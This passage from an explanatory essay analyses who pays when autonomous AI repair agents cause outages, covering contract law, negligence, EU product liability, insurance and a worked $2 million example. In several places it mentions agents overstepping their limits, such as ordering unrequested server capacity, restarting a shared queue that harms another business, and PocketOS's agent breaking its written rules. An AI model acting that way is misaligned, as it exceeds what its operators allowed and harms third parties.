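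US law on electronic transactions takes a similar approach to contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, recognises "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it at the time. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made this way, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. So if a shop's repair agent orders $40,000 of extra server capacity, the shop will probably have to pay.

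These statutes concern contracts, and liability is harder to settle when an outage harms someone who has no contract with the company that caused it. If a shop's employee carelessly crashes a payment company's system, the shop is liable for the employee's negligence, even if it chose and trained that person well. Software can't be negligent in the legal sense, so the victim of an agent's mistake would have to show that the shop itself had been careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent. The tribunal in *Moffatt* based liability on the company's own carelessness, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

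A shop that had tested its agent and given it a narrow token might therefore escape liability for an action that no competent engineer would have taken. Courts could prevent this by judging the agent's action as if an employee had taken it. This seems the better rule, even though the shop would be paying for defects in a model it can't inspect, because otherwise a company could reduce its liability by replacing its engineers with agents.

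Delta's claims would also work differently against an agent's operator. Trespass would be harder to prove because an operator may not know what its agent is doing, whereas CrowdStrike's staff knew they were sending the file. The question of authorisation under the CFAA, which *Amazon v. Perplexity* left partly open, raises a similar difficulty. Gross negligence might be easier to prove in some cases. An operator that lets an agent change a live system with an unrestricted token, no trial run and nobody watching would struggle to show even slight care, especially now that the press has reported what can happen.

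At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), criticised companies that blame their agents, objecting to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of human control, records later showed that it had done what it was told. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) points out that PocketOS's agent was different because it broke its written rules. The agent did stay within the access its token gave it.

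Ferguson's remarks are not law, and he doesn't think companies should answer for everything their AI makes possible. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews, because he thought a company should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product illegally. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Ferguson also suggested at the Reuters event that the FTC's powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers. That could help a business find out that an agent had harmed it, but an FTC case would not necessarily get the business any money.

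### Making the developer pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In technically complex cases, a court can presume a defect if proving it would be excessively difficult. Manufacturers are also liable for defects in updates they control, and they can't exclude or limit their liability to victims by contract.

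Such a law would not have helped Delta, because only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, or purely financial loss. If a defective agent wipes a family's photographs, the family may be able to claim from the agent's developer, but a shop that loses its order records in the same way can't. Under such a law, a passenger injured while stranded would have been better placed to claim than Delta, though it would have been difficult to prove that a software defect caused the injury.

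Businesses in Europe must therefore still rely on contracts and national negligence law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make some claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

In the United States, a draft bill called the SAFE AI Act goes further and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill is at an early stage, with one Republican supporter. Its value to a business harmed by an outage would depend on whether the final law covered purely financial loss.

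There is a good case for making developers liable, because they can change how a model behaves for every customer at once and the largest can afford to pay. But the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't choose the token that a shop gives its agent, and can't see which queue is shared with other businesses. If the developer always paid, shops would have less reason to limit what their agents can do. A law that let the developer recover part of the cost from a careless operator would preserve that incentive.

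### What insurers will cover

Insurance can pay for an outage without anyone first proving who was at fault. CrowdStrike reports that insurance will fully cover the settlements it has offered to some customers. But United Airlines' cyber insurer told a court that it owed nothing because other parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

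An insurer that pays a claim may try to recover the money from the company that caused the loss. In February 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court let insurers continue two lawsuits against the software company Blackbaud over a ransomware attack that had harmed their policyholders. The insurers were suing for breach of their policyholders' contracts with Blackbaud (Gross, 2026, *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*). If a contract caps liability, an insurer suing under it would normally face the same cap as its policyholder.

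Some insurers are trying to avoid covering AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurance policies, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and physical damage, so they may make little difference to a company that has caused an outage. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability policies, which are much more likely to cover mistakes in technical work. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, so an operator with that exclusion could find that its policy doesn't cover its agent's repairs.

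### A $2 million loss

Suppose a ticket seller and an online shop use the same payment company. On the morning that tickets for a popular concert go on sale, the shop's repair agent restarts a queue that serves both businesses. The ticket seller can't take payments for three hours and loses $2 million in profit. Its contract with the payment company caps liability at $100,000, and it has no contract with the shop.

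Assume that the payment company broke its contract by letting the outage happen, and that the contract doesn't exclude lost profits. Leaving out legal costs, the final shares under each rule would be:

| Rule | Ticket seller | Payment company | Shop | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract only | $1.9 million | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence, with the economic loss rule | $1.9 million | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
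| Negligence, with an exception to the rule | $700,000 | $100,000 | $1.2 million | $0 |
| Gross negligence by the payment company | $0 | $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| Computer trespass by the shop | $1.9 million | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | $1.9 million | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Ticket seller's insurance | $900,000 | $100,000 | $0 | Insurer: $1 million |
| Ticket seller's insurance, with an AI exclusion | $1.9 million | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
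| Developer liability that covers financial loss | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | Developer: $1.9 million |

If a court makes an exception to the economic loss rule, it may divide responsibility. In the table's example, the court finds the shop 60% at fault and the payment company 40%. The shop owes 60% of $2 million, or $1.2 million. The payment company's share would be $800,000, but the cap reduces this to $100,000, and the ticket seller loses the other $700,000. A small shop might not have $1.2 million, so the ticket seller could lose even more.

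In the table's gross negligence case, the payment company is assumed to be solely responsible and the court refuses to apply the cap. That might happen if the company had let any customer restart a shared queue without testing how this would affect the others. In the trespass case, the payment company sues the shop for entering its system without permission and recovers the $100,000 it paid the ticket seller. It could also claim the cost of repairing its system. The ticket seller might try to sue the shop too, but it did not own the computer.

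The insurance policy in the table covers failures at a supplier. After the payment company pays $100,000, the ticket seller has $1.9 million of losses left. It pays the first $250,000 itself, and the insurer pays $1 million of the remaining $1.65 million because that is the policy's limit. The ticket seller is left with a loss of $900,000. Many such policies also have a waiting period of several hours, so the insurer might owe nothing for a three-hour outage.

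The table has no row for attribution because attribution doesn't decide how much anyone pays. *Moffatt* and the electronic transactions laws make it harder for the shop to blame its agent, but the ticket seller still needs a claim that covers its loss.

In five of the nine rows, the ticket seller bears $1.9 million, although it had the least control over what happened. It could have arranged a second payment provider, but the shop could have limited its agent more cheaply, and the payment company could have blocked outsiders from restarting a shared queue. If the aim is to prevent outages, the usual rules put most of the cost on the wrong company.

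The payment company could improve on this without waiting for new laws. It could let repair agents change shared systems only if their operators agree to compensate other customers, for example up to $500,000, and prove that their insurance covers AI. The contract would have to give those customers an explicit right to claim. In the example, the shop's insurer would pay $500,000, the payment company would pay $100,000, and the ticket seller's loss would fall to $1.4 million. Some small shops would not be able to buy the insurance, but their agents could still diagnose a fault and ask the payment company's staff to fix it.
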